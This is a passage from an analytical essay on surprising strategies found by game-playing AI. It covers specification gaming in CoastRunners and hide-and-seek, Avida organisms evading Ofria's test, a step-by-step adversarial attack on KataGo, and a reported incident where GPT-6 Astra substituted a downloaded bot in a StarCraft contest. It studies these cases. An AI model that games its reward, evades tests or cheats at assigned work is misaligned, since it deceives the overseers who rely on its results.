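AlphaStar's unusual play did not always succeed. In a further exhibition game, MaNa beat a new version that built large numbers of Stalkers, a common ranged unit. He won through careful scouting and a powerful army of Immortals, according to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019). This fits Volz's suggestion that surprise had helped AlphaStar earlier, but the new version had trained for only seven days and had a more restricted view of the map.

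The version that reached Grandmaster later that year had weaknesses too. It lost one game to an unorthodox army of only flying units, and MaNa said he could still spot some of its flaws. In *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, Irpan (2019) described what he saw as the rough consensus, that AlphaStar had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game but won through very good mechanics, meaning fast and precise unit control.

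### The dispute over speed and view

If AlphaStar won mainly through fast, precise control of its units, its victories are weaker evidence of good strategy. In the first matches, it averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. DeepMind presented this as evidence that AlphaStar had not won by clicking faster. DeepMind later added that TLO's figure was high partly because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's effective speed in short bursts sometimes exceeded both players'. Bursts matter because a few seconds of fighting can decide a game.

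The first version of AlphaStar also had a wider view than human players, who see only part of the map in detail and must keep moving the camera. It could see the details of every visible unit at once, but it could not see enemy units outside its own units' sight.

For the ranked games, DeepMind made AlphaStar use a camera view and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. Some differences from human play remained, such as AlphaStar's ability to select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can. TLO considered the new conditions "very fair", but by then he was a co-author of the paper. Vinyals and colleagues found that raising the action limit made AlphaStar weaker in training, possibly because it spent more effort on fine control and less on learning different strategies.

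Scientific American reported that AlphaStar won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players under these conditions. Its rating was 6,275 with Protoss, its best race, and 5,835 with Zerg, its worst. TLO's rating, calculated the same way, was 6,334. The results show that AlphaStar could compete with professionals without an obvious advantage in speed or vision, but they don't show how much its unusual strategies contributed.

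### Did AlphaStar feint?

Park and colleagues list AlphaStar among their examples of AI deception. Citing its game data, they write that it learned to feint, sending forces to an area as a distraction with no intention of attacking there. They add that this helped it defeat 99.8% of active human players.

Park and colleagues give thin evidence for this. They searched Cicero's game transcripts themselves, but for AlphaStar they cite a January 2019 Vox article by the journalist Kelsey Piper. DeepMind announced the 99.8% ranking nine months later, so the article could describe only the earlier version of AlphaStar, which had a wider view and looser limits on its speed. AlphaStar also played only a tiny fraction of the players ranked below it, so the ranking is not a count of victories.

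DeepMind's researchers do not describe any feints in the *Nature* paper or in either announcement. The sacrificed Oracles come closest, but DeepMind says they disrupted the opponent's workers and economy, which would be a real attack even if it also drew defenders away.

The claim is still plausible. StarCraft hides enemy movements, and AlphaStar learned from 971,000 recordings of games between fairly strong human players, who sometimes feint. If feints won games in the league, training would have reinforced them.

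A retreat can look like a feint. TLO praised AlphaStar for engaging and pulling back at the right times. If it sends units forward, meets a stronger army and withdraws, the opponent may have moved defenders unnecessarily, even though AlphaStar gained nothing from the diversion. It is also hard to establish that AlphaStar never intended to attack, because it chooses actions without searching ahead and, unlike Cicero, keeps no separate record of a plan.

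Researchers could test the claim using the replays DeepMind released of the early matches and the ranked games. They could look for cases in which a small force drew defenders away before the main army attacked elsewhere, and check whether these happened more often than chance would predict. A stronger test would restart the game from those positions with an opponent that ignored the small force. If AlphaStar then stopped sending such forces, or changed where its main army attacked, its behaviour would depend on the opponent's reaction.

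A human player, MaNa, carried out one of the clearest diversions in the professional matches. In the exhibition game, he repeatedly flew a few units into AlphaStar's base and out again. AlphaStar kept bringing its army home to deal with them, which gave MaNa time to build the force that won.

### What people have learned from the programs

A strategy that is unexpected at first can become part of ordinary play. Silver and colleagues give a small example from an informal game in 2015, in which Fan Hui answered one of AlphaGo's moves differently than AlphaGo had predicted, but preferred the predicted reply in his commentary afterwards. In Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, a Go player said after the Lee match that their own play seemed to have improved within a week.

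*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, using a strong Go program to estimate the quality of each one. After superhuman programs appeared, professionals made better decisions and played new moves more often, and these tended to be better than the new moves played before. The timing suggests the programs were responsible, but a historical comparison cannot rule out every other cause. Players could also have improved partly by memorising the programs' moves without understanding them.

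In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to strategic ideas, and kept the ideas that another program could learn from examples and that were uncommon in human games. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then attempted new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions. The study was small, and some of the gain may have come from practice with that kind of puzzle, but the result suggests that experts can learn ideas from a program's play even when nobody designed the program to explain them.

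## Winning strategies the designers did not want

Go professionals studied AlphaGo's strange moves and adopted some of the ideas. In other cases, designers have responded to unexpected strategies by fixing the game.

Some unexpected strategies are new ways of playing that the designers welcome, such as AlphaGo's move 37. Others exploit a loophole, a gap between the rules or simulator as written and the game the designers intended. A third kind works only against the opponents a system faced in training.

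Two tests help distinguish good play from strategies that exploit a loophole or depend on particular opponents. The first is to repair the suspected fault in the rules, scoring or simulator. If the strategy then stops winning, it was exploiting a loophole. The second is to keep the rules the same and bring in strong opponents the system has never faced in training, preferably after they have studied its games. If the strategy fails against them, it depended on the old opponents. A strategy that passes both tests is good play, even if it looks odd.

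Move 37 relies only on the ordinary rules of Go, so there is no flaw in the game to fix, and AlphaGo played it in a win against a champion it had never trained against. AlphaStar's massed Stalkers had presumably won games in training, but they lost to MaNa, whom AlphaStar had never trained against.

The repair test depends on someone knowing what the designers wanted, but the designers often find out only when they see a strategy they dislike. Training cannot help, because it reinforces whatever scores well. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, argue that finding a loophole takes the same ability as finding a brilliant new move, and that the difference lies in how well the designers specified the task.

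### Scoring well by the letter

Researchers call it specification gaming when a system scores well on its objective as written, but in a way its designers did not want. A standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016), which describes a program trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The program found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing. It circled there, hitting them repeatedly while it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way. Its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

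The program misled nobody. Clark and Amodei had assumed that a high score meant a good race, and in this game it did not.

### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment shows that loopholes can appear late in training, after many sensible-looking strategies. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a game between small teams of simulated hiders and seekers in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Players could drag objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Neither team was directly rewarded for using objects.

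The two teams trained against each other over hundreds of millions of games.

| Games played (approximate) | Team | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase, hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Block doorways and build shelters with boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers | Push a ramp to the shelter and climb over the wall |
| 110 million | Hiders | Drag the ramps away and lock them before building |
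| 380 million | Seekers | Climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building |

Each team's new behaviour created a harder problem for the other, so nobody had to design those problems. Once the hiders could build a shelter, chasing brought the seekers little reward, so any accidental success with a ramp stood out in training. Once the seekers could use ramps, the hiders benefited from removing them.

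Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies to emerge after players learned to lock the ramps, but players then learned to ride boxes, which the researchers call box surfing. This was possible because a player moves by applying a force to its own body, and the simulator allowed this even when the player was not standing on the floor. A player that stood on a box and held on to it could therefore move the box along with itself.

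Box surfing fails the repair test because it would stop working if players could push themselves only from the floor. But Baker and colleagues left it in and reported it as one of the stages, and the hiders learned to counter it. Whether to call it a loophole or an ingenious use of tools depends partly on what the designers were prepared to accept.

The designers were less happy with some other strategies. In early versions of the arena, some hiders learned to take a box and run away with it forever, so the designers added a penalty for leaving the play area. Some hiders used errors in how the simulator handled collisions to force ramps out of the arena. Some seekers found that running a ramp into a wall at the right angle launched them into the air. The ramp strategies would be worthless to a real robot, since real ramps and walls do not have the simulator's errors.

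No one foresaw these exploits, not even the designers who wrote the arena and its rules. A list of forbidden tricks drawn up before training would probably have missed all of them. People found the exploits by watching the games, which works only if an observer can see the exploit.

### The organisms that played dead

An older case shows that a loophole can defeat the test itself. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects accounts from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. One came from Charles Ofria, who worked with Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Programs that perform certain calculations on the numbers they receive get more processing time, so they copy themselves faster.

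Ofria wanted to study how the organisms cope with harmful mutations while preventing them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. If it was faster than its parent, he deleted it. This should have kept copying speeds flat.

The organisms' replication rates stayed flat for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers, so they looked dead in the test. In the main population, where the inputs were different, they copied themselves quickly.

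Ofria first tried to fix this by giving the test the same random inputs as the main environment. The organisms then evolved to perform the speed-enhancing calculations only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of appearing slow in the test, and if it survived, it could still benefit from them afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test, tracking copying speed in the main population, and removing any organism that became faster than its ancestors.

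This fits the behavioural definition of deception well. The organisms regularly caused Ofria to hold a false belief about how fast they could copy themselves, because selection deleted every organism that was fast in the test and those that were fast only outside it survived. The organisms were short strings of instructions with no model of Ofria, the test or anything else, so this was not deception under the intentional definition.

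Ofria's problem arose because the organisms' test scores determined which of them survived, and the organisms could detect a difference between the test setting and the real one. Neither condition requires intelligence. The same problem can arise whenever a test both selects systems and looks different from normal use.

### Beating KataGo

Researchers can attack a finished program the way AlphaStar's exploiters attacked the main agents. In an early example, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies*, 2020) trained attackers against simulated humanoid players of simple physical games. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker. The trained blocker won 86% of the time by collapsing on the ground and twitching. The runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the attack mostly stopped working.

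Those runners were not especially good at anything. KataGo is a different matter. It is a free Go program, trained by self-play along the lines of AlphaGo Zero, and it plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat it, in four steps:

1. **Freeze the victim.** KataGo stopped learning, so the attacker had a fixed target. This is also the position of anyone facing a released program.
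2. **Predict its replies.** The attacker's search used KataGo's own network, instead of the attacker's, to predict KataGo's replies. That required access to the network's outputs for any position, but not to its internal parameters.
3. **Learn from one side only.** Training reinforced the attacker's moves and ignored KataGo's, since the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. **Start with easy victims.** A beginner would never win a game against the full program and so would have nothing to learn from. The attacker therefore began against early, weak versions of KataGo. It moved to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough, and finally to versions that searched.

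The first successful attack was a little disappointing because it relied partly on a loophole in the scoring. The attacker took a corner, scattered some hopeless stones through KataGo's territory and waited for KataGo to pass. The game ended once both sides had passed. Human players would have agreed to remove the hopeless stones, and KataGo would have won, but the computer rules in use counted them as alive, so KataGo lost. Changing the scoring removes the win, although KataGo had been given the computer rules and could have captured the stones. Wang and colleagues blocked the attack with a simple rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained the attacker again.

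The second attack wins under human rules too. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling its liberties, the empty points next to it. The attacker makes a small, secure group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring and gradually fills its liberties. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved, then loses dozens of stones at once. One hypothesis is that the network evaluates a group by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring, that information can travel all the way round, so the network may count the same liberties more than once.

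This attacker won every game when KataGo played without search. It won more than 97% when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, well beyond what KataGo needs to beat human professionals. Even with 10 million simulations per move, KataGo lost 72% of the time. More search did not help much because it relied on the same mistaken evaluations. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

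The attacker is weak enough at Go that human amateurs can beat it, so its strategy fails the new-opponent test badly. KataGo also fails the test in another sense. It handled rings well enough against copies of itself, which seldom built them, but failed against an opponent that did.

The ring attack also complicates the idea that deception needs hidden information. Every stone was visible, but the attacker still won by creating positions that KataGo misjudged, which it found by using a model of how KataGo would respond. This is closer to exploiting an opponent's false belief than anything in a poker program's table of probabilities, though the attacker's search predicted only moves and did not separately estimate what KataGo believed.

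### Why a person could copy the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of Wang's co-authors, studied the attacker's games and used its strategy himself, without a computer's help during play. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public Go server and also beat other strong Go programs with it.

Many weaknesses in neural networks are useless to a person because exploiting them requires precise changes that only a computer can calculate. The attack on KataGo, however, can be explained in a few sentences. It is slow and does not depend on exact timing, and KataGo does not react while the ring closes, so a person has time to correct a small mistake. Playing elsewhere on the board in the meantime also helps.

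The result is more serious because a person could learn the attack. This rules out the suspicion that the attacker had only found a fault in one copy of the software, or a sequence of moves that worked by accident. Several programs with separately trained networks had the same weakness.

### Defences

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with rings to its self-play training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others by training a new attacker against each defended program.

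| Defence | How it works | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions | Self-play includes games that start from ring positions | 91% |
| Repeated rounds | Train an attacker, train KataGo to beat it, and do this nine times | 81% |
| Different network | A vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly, replaces the usual design | 78% |

The first two defences protected KataGo against the attacks it had trained on but not against new ones, even though most of the new attacks were still variations on the ring. The third result suggests that the usual network design is not solely to blame, because a vision transformer does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour.

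A Go program should be easy to defend, because the rules are exact, the simulator is perfect, the program is far stronger than its opponents, and its training consists entirely of playing against an adversary. Enough training may still fix the weakness to rings in particular. The 2024 results give more reason to doubt that a program will become safe from this sort of attack simply by getting stronger.

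A program can be superhuman on average and still have a gross blind spot. Suppose it wins 99% of its ordinary games but always loses if a certain position arises. If that position arises once in 10,000 games, the program's win rate drops from 99% to 98.99%. This drop is too small to detect in a normal match and gives training almost no signal to correct the fault. But an opponent who can bring the position about in nine games out of ten cuts the win rate to about 10%.

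An equilibrium strategy would have no such weakness, but self-play in Go only approximates one, with no guarantee of how closely. A long winning record is good evidence of how a program does against the opponents it has played, but not of how it would do against someone looking for its worst case.

### Inside the game and outside it

The strange strategies so far all used actions inside the game. The hiders pushed boxes, and KataGo's attacker placed stones. An action is inside a game if the rules or the simulator define it and it changes only the state of the game. An action outside the game changes something else, such as a file, another program or the record of who won.

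A program that can only make game moves can occasionally affect things outside the game. Lehman and colleagues describe a student competition in the 1990s for programs that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry had evolved to open with a move an enormous distance away. Its opponents tried to enlarge their stored copy of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. This strategy could evolve only because the opponents' software had a fault and the evolutionary process rewarded wins of any sort.

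A language model with access to a computer does not have to find an unwanted strategy by accident, as a StarCraft contest showed. In the StarSkirmish project, language models write bots that play StarCraft: Brood War against one another and against bots by human programmers. Kotzer (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*, reports that a contest on 2 October 2026 included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and a human-written bot called Pluto. When Astra's bot was losing, Astra downloaded Stardust, one of the best StarCraft bots, which Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had written in 2020, and used it in place of its own.

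The organiser, Kai McPheeters, wrote on social media that he was rolling back Astra's code "so its not contaminated" and letting it continue. A spectator, Rod Breslau, claimed that Astra "got frustrated", but this is a guess about the cause.

Europa Press' *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026) reports that after the rollback, Astra's own code beat the high-level bots, leaving only Pluto to beat. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026), McPheeters asked that Sunday whether Astra could avoid going 0–1000, and two hours later posted that it could not. He did not name the opponent, but it was probably Pluto.

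### What the rules said

The contest grew out of a benchmark with public rules. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), dated a week before the incident, gives each model an hour to write a bot in C++. Models could compile their code, play practice games and read reports on those games. They also had a command line and research subagents, which are helper copies of a model that look things up.

These rules make clear that the purpose is to measure how strong a bot each model can write, but they do not explicitly ban using an existing bot. The set-up even included some reuse, since every model could read the code of three demonstration bots. The live contest ran for much longer than an hour and may have had its own instructions, so it is not possible to tell from the benchmark's rules what Astra had been told.

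McPheeters scaled the benchmark so that Stardust scores 100 and the weakest demonstration bot scores 0. A model that submitted an exact copy of Stardust would score about 100 without writing anything itself. Such copying is specification gaming, and it fails the repair test because it would no longer count as a win if the rules required the code to be the model's own.

The next version, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), closed the route in a different way, by giving models no web search or other internet access. It was published on 15 October and does not link the change to the incident. Astra came first among the nine models tested, partly by practising against strong bots from early in the hour, while its own bot was still losing to them. Its bot won only 7% of its games against the three best human-written bots, one of which was Stardust. A copy of Stardust would win about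 half its games against the original, so downloading one had been far more effective than an hour of honest work.

### What a system is able to do

AlphaStar could not have done what Astra did, because its actions were all orders to units in StarCraft II, and no combination of them could fetch a file from the internet. Yet AlphaStar had vastly more possible commands at each step than there are programs on Astra's command line. The number of actions available to a system therefore doesn't show what those actions can affect, which is what matters.

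AlphaStar had no opportunity to cheat in this way, so its clean record is not evidence that it was disposed to play fair. For the same reason, the record does not show that Astra is more inclined to cheat than AlphaStar was. The later benchmark cut off the internet, which made downloading impossible but did not show what Astra would do with the connection restored.

The bots that Astra writes are also narrow. The swap happened while a general system was choosing which program to enter. Even when every player in a contest is narrow, whatever builds the players can still act outside the game.

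One incident is not enough to estimate how often Astra copies a rival's bot when it is losing a long contest. It also does not show that Astra had treated copying as forbidden, since that depends on instructions that the news reports do not quote. Kotzer writes that the model resorted to "lie, cheat and steal", but the article describes no lie. Entering someone else's bot could have misled viewers about who wrote it, but there is no report that Astra disguised the code or denied what it had done. McPheeters had reversed the change by the end of the day.

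The incident is also poor evidence of a habit learned from games, because Astra's job was to write a program that played StarCraft, and copying a better program is a shortcut available in almost any programming job. McPheeters could rerun the contest many times with internet access and vary the instructions. Some runs would have no rule about other people's code, some would forbid using it, and some would also require the model to list its sources. Copying despite an explicit ban would be much stronger evidence of a disposition to cheat, and a false list of sources would be evidence of deception.

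## The argument that skill at deception in games is dangerous outside them

A poker program can only fold, call or bet, but some researchers treat its bluffs as a warning about AI in general. Park and colleagues count Pluribus, AlphaStar and Cicero among the systems that have "learned how to deceive", and they want strict regulation of such systems. Whether the games support that conclusion depends on what a program learns when it learns to bluff.

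### Competence and disposition

A woman can be scrupulously honest with her clients and family and still bluff superbly at a weekly card game. The friends who lose money to her there would happily trust her with their house keys. She has the competence to mislead people when the situation calls for it, but she lacks a general disposition to mislead, which is a tendency to do it across situations, including new ones. A compulsive liar whom nobody believes has the disposition but hardly any of the competence.

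A person can have a disposition that never shows, such as an employee who is inclined to steal but has never been alone with the till. An observer therefore learns little about how someone behaves elsewhere from watching them bluff at poker, since everyone at the table has the same reason to bluff. To learn more, the observer would have to change the situation, for example by giving the player something to gain from misleading people who have not agreed to play.

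Park and colleagues do not distinguish between being disposed to deceive and being able to. They warn about successors to Cicero that "tend towards deceptive strategies", but their main proposal for regulators covers any system "capable of deception", an ability that honest card players and nearly all other adults have.

The card player is a misleading model of a poker program in one respect. She bluffs with abilities she uses in the rest of her life, such as guessing what other people think and keeping a straight face, and she could also use them to cheat a client. A table of betting probabilities has no such abilities, and it is neither honest nor deceptive outside poker because it does nothing there.

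### Three ways out of a game

Behaviour learned in a game could appear outside it, which is called carry-over here, by three routes:

- **Reusing the policy.** Someone runs the trained program, unchanged, in a new setting.
- **Reusing the method.** Someone gives the learning algorithm a new task and a new reward, and trains a new program.
- **Training a general model.** A language model learns to mislead people in games and then does so while answering emails or writing code.

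A game-playing policy can be reused only on a task with the same inputs and outputs as the game. Pluribus could not negotiate a salary, for example, because it takes in only cards and bets and can only fold, call or raise. Someone could secretly connect it to an online poker site and win real money, but the program would still be playing poker, and the harm would come from the person who entered it.

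Reusing a method is much easier, as Ataraxos's developers showed when they used its techniques to build programs for Hanabi and *dou dizhu*. Experiments on language models can test whether games change a general model's behaviour elsewhere.

### The argument in five steps

The case for worrying about narrow systems runs as follows:

1. Misleading others often helps to win.
2. Training a system to win finds such behaviour, even when the designers do not want it.
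3. What the system learns is a disposition to mislead, and not a skill tied to the game.
4. People use narrow systems in settings where misleading others pays.
5. Narrow systems can do serious harm in those settings.

Therefore, being narrow does not make a system safe.

This conclusion is modest. Someone can accept it and still think that narrow systems are much less dangerous than general ones.

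### From winning to misleading

Good evidence supports the claim that misleading others often helps a player win. In Kuhn poker, a first player who bets every king and never bluffs loses twice as much, on average, as one who follows an equilibrium strategy. Park and colleagues think deception is especially likely to emerge in games with a social element, such as Diplomacy.

How much deception helps depends on the payoffs. Players don't need to bluff in Kuhn poker once the bet reaches twice the ante. In the DeepMind team's version of Diplomacy with contracts, programs that broke their agreements did worse than the others when most players punished them. Even Cicero seems to have won mainly through its moves rather than its messages. It is fair to say that deception often helps, but success at bluffing in one game does not show that bluffing would work in another, let alone in business.

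There is also good evidence that training can produce deception nobody programmed. Park and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which Meta researchers trained a program to bargain with people over items. It learned to feign interest in items it did not want, so that it could later appear to compromise by giving them up.

Suppose a program and a person must divide two balls and a hat. Each ball is worth 5 points to the program and 2 to the person, while the hat is worth nothing to the program and 6 to the person. If the program admits that it does not want the hat, the person can claim the hat and ask for one of the balls as well, which leaves the program with 5 points. If the program pretends to want the hat, it can offer to give it up in return for both balls and score 10. Training on the score alone will favour the pretence, provided the program tries it often enough to learn that it works.

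The Meta bargaining program was rewarded for good deals but not for honesty, so it is weak evidence that training produces behavior its designers do not want. A better example in the same survey is a simulated robot hand at OpenAI. Its designers wanted it to grasp a ball, but they rewarded it when human reviewers, watching from a single camera angle, approved of its grasp. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to be holding the ball but was not touching it.

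Both examples are open to the objection that designers can change the reward. A second camera would presumably have spoiled the robot's trick. Poker researchers wanted their programs to bluff, and Cicero's developers deliberately left its planner free to abandon an agreement. In none of these cases did training produce deception after the designers had identified it and removed the reward for it. Ofria's digital organisms come closest, since they evolved a second way to pass his test after he had blocked the first, though he eventually found a measure that worked.

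### Does a poker program have a disposition to mislead?

The third step is the weakest, at least for narrow systems. A poker policy maps cards and bets to more bets. It cannot take a job interview or a tax return as input, so it cannot have a tendency to lie in either. It does have something like a disposition to bluff, because it will bluff in hands that did not occur in training, but that disposition is limited to poker.

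Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Stuart Russell* (2018) that programs like AlphaGo and the chess computer Deep Blue pose no threat to humanity. He calls AlphaGo's ability to judge positions remarkable. Even with search turned off, so that it can only compare the positions its legal moves would produce, it plays at a professional level. With search, it looks 40 to 60 moves ahead. But it evaluates only Go positions. In Go, the rules are known and the whole board is visible, and neither condition holds in most of life.

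Many game-playing programs also have no representation of what they are trying to achieve. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe* (2020), Russell explains this using two common types of reinforcement learning. Q-learning learns how much reward to expect from each action, while policy search adjusts the policy directly. In both, the reward comes from outside and shapes the program during training, but the program holds no description of the objective that it could examine or question.

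AlphaGo's policy network fits this description. The complete program is a less clear case, because its value network predicts the winner, and that prediction represents success. But the prediction is about a board position, and the program has no further aim, such as beating people or being admired, that it could pursue by other means.

A program with no general goal of winning will not seek out new contests, but it also cannot detect that its objective is a bad one. If a company trained such a program to maximise sales, and misleading customers raised sales, the program would have no way to detect that the company might object.

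The best support for the third step comes from systems that do many kinds of work. A network that plays games, sends messages and writes code might learn one broad rule, such as doing whatever gets the result, because that is simpler than a separate rule for each task. Such a system also has more ways to act on the rule. *CheatBench* (2026) tests this by giving general AI agents 30 chess puzzles and 20 Go positions, all favourable, and telling them to win. The opponent is Stockfish or KataGo, which the test presents as another model's agent. Instead of finding the winning moves, an agent can edit the live files that hold the game and the opponent, or use the opponent's engine to rank its own moves, and a judge checks for both.

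AlphaGo could not fail this test, because it can only output moves. A general agent could have changed the files, so leaving them alone is at least some evidence about its disposition. But a model that asked an engine for help might not be disposed to cheat, since the instructions do not explicitly forbid asking for help.

Cicero is the hardest case to classify. Its language model can write about almost anything, as the message about a girlfriend showed, but the component that works out which plans will succeed considers only Diplomacy orders. If someone used the language model for customer service, it would still write fluently, but without the planning component. It might still imitate falsehoods it had learned from human players, which would be a reason to test it before using it.

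### From games to real settings

The fourth step is that people use narrow systems where misleading others is an advantage. The poker researchers lend this some support, since they have uses such as negotiation and finance in mind. Park and colleagues add that successors to Cicero may advise politicians and business leaders. If those systems favoured deceptive strategies, they could increase deception in politics and business, even if the organisations that bought them had not intended it.

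These are forecasts about use, which is a separate question from how far narrow competitive systems have already spread into such work. Political advice is also a poor example for a narrow system. A program that could advise a minister on strategy would have to understand much more than a map with 34 supply centres, so it would no longer be narrow.

Settings also differ in whether someone can benefit from deception repeatedly or only once. A poker player can bluff the same opponent for years without breaking a rule, while a supplier who misleads a customer may lose the account or end up in court. Programs trained on single deals will not learn about these consequences unless someone includes them in the reward.

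The fifth step concerns harm, which even a narrow system can cause. It can take only a few kinds of action, but each can have large effects. A program that can only buy and sell shares, for example, can still bankrupt its owner. A short list of actions is easy to limit, though. The owner can cap the size of each trade, or require a person to approve every contract above a certain value. An agent with a command line and an internet connection can't be limited so simply.

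The argument depends on what "serious harm" means. A narrow system could plausibly commit fraud against thousands of customers, which would be serious. Park and colleagues also discuss loss of human control over AI, but they describe it as arising from systems that recognise when humans are testing them, acquire resources and pursue their own goals. A table that specifies when to bluff does none of this, and Russell's remarks about AlphaGo apply fully to it.

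### The argument without a disposition

The steps about use and harm do not require the deployed program to be the one that played the game. Someone who wants a program to negotiate car sales will train a new one. That suggests a better version of the argument, which drops the third step:

1. In many tasks outside games, misleading people raises the score that designers have chosen.
2. The methods that learned to bluff in games will find whatever raises the score.
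3. Organisations will train narrow systems for such tasks with these methods.
4. Some of those systems can do serious harm.

In this version of the argument, the method learns deception again because the new task also rewards it, rather than carrying any dishonesty over from the game.

Suppose a company trains a program to sell used cars, and the program can either mention a car's known fault or leave it out. Leaving it out raises the average profit by $300 before any complaints, and each complaint costs the company $5,000. If 2% of the buyers complain, the expected cost is $100 per car, so training on total profit will favour leaving the fault out. If 10% complain, the expected cost is $500, and training will favour disclosure, as it will at any complaint rate above 6%.

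That calculation assumes that the complaints reach the training process. If they arrive months later and go to a different department, the program's reward includes the extra $300 but none of the cost. The program will then learn to hide faults whatever the complaint rate, even if its designers never wanted this or thought about it.

This version avoids several objections to the first. The objection that a poker policy has no output outside poker does not apply, because nobody reuses the policy. An honest person can bluff well at cards, but the argument no longer relies on play as evidence of character. Whether machines can intend to deceive also matters less, because a buyer who pays too much for a faulty car loses the same amount whether the program intended it or not.

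Without the third step, the games demonstrate that these methods can discover deception, but they are no longer a cause of the danger, which would exist even if nobody had ever taught a computer to play poker. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) describes algorithms that choose what people see on social media. He believes they learned to make users' preferences more predictable because predictable users click more. The reward given to such an algorithm is enough to produce the problem he describes, without any training in games.

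### How well the methods travel

The second version of the argument still assumes that the methods work outside games, which some researchers have doubted. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argues that success at Go may not carry over to many other problems, because both players in Go can see the whole board. Different tasks probably need different built-in machinery. Tree search suits board games, for example, while problems involving social coalitions may need a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want.

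Later results have answered part of this. Programs have since reached a very high level in StarCraft II, six-player poker and Stratego, all of which hide information. But the paper was right that one method would not be enough. Poker and Diplomacy both needed methods that AlphaGo did not have, and each new domain took years of expert work.

Russell drew a different lesson from the same limits. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called AlphaGo harmless itself but a step towards dangerous AI. He said AI progresses by removing simplifying assumptions one at a time, such as the assumption that a program can see the whole situation. He roughly estimated that each removal multiplies the range of things AI can do by a thousand. By that account, the poker and Stratego programs matter more because they work without that assumption than because they bluff.

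Getting enough practice is a harder problem. Programs like Ataraxos train in an accurate simulator, but no one has an accurate simulator of car buyers. A company could let its program learn from real customers, but that would be slow, and failed tricks would annoy them. It could instead train a model to imitate customers, much as Cicero's developers did with Diplomacy players. Language models make this easier, and Abdulhai and colleagues have already used them as the buyers in simulated house sales. A program trained on simulated buyers might find some tricks that work only in the simulation and others that also work on people.

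Starace and colleagues are more confident that the methods will spread. They argue that programs built to deceive players in social games use the same principles as disinformation campaigns, and that game chatbots that build rapport resemble the tools of identity thieves. In the 18 papers they reviewed, they found that low-stakes and high-stakes applications shared training methods and objectives. They add that publishing a technique is enough to spread it, even if nobody repurposes it maliciously.

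The similarity between the methods used in games and in fraud is reasonable evidence that the techniques could transfer, but it does not show that research on games has led to any actual fraud. The similarity is also much closer for chatbots than for poker programs. A program that wins a player's trust through conversation is already doing most of what a confidence trickster does. Pluribus, which plays poker, would need a new set of actions, a new model of its opponents and a new reward before it could defraud anyone.

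### Aguirre's three properties

If the second version is right, rules that exempt a system just because it is narrow will miss some dangerous ones. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has proposed rules that depend heavily on whether a system is narrow. On his website, Keep The Future Human, he argues that nobody should build systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence until we can guarantee that they are secure.

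Aguirre calls a system autonomous if it can carry out long or complex tasks in the real world without much human oversight. A general system can do many kinds of work, including work nobody specifically trained it for. An intelligent system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* gives examples of systems with only one of these properties. An auction bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable but narrow and easy to control.

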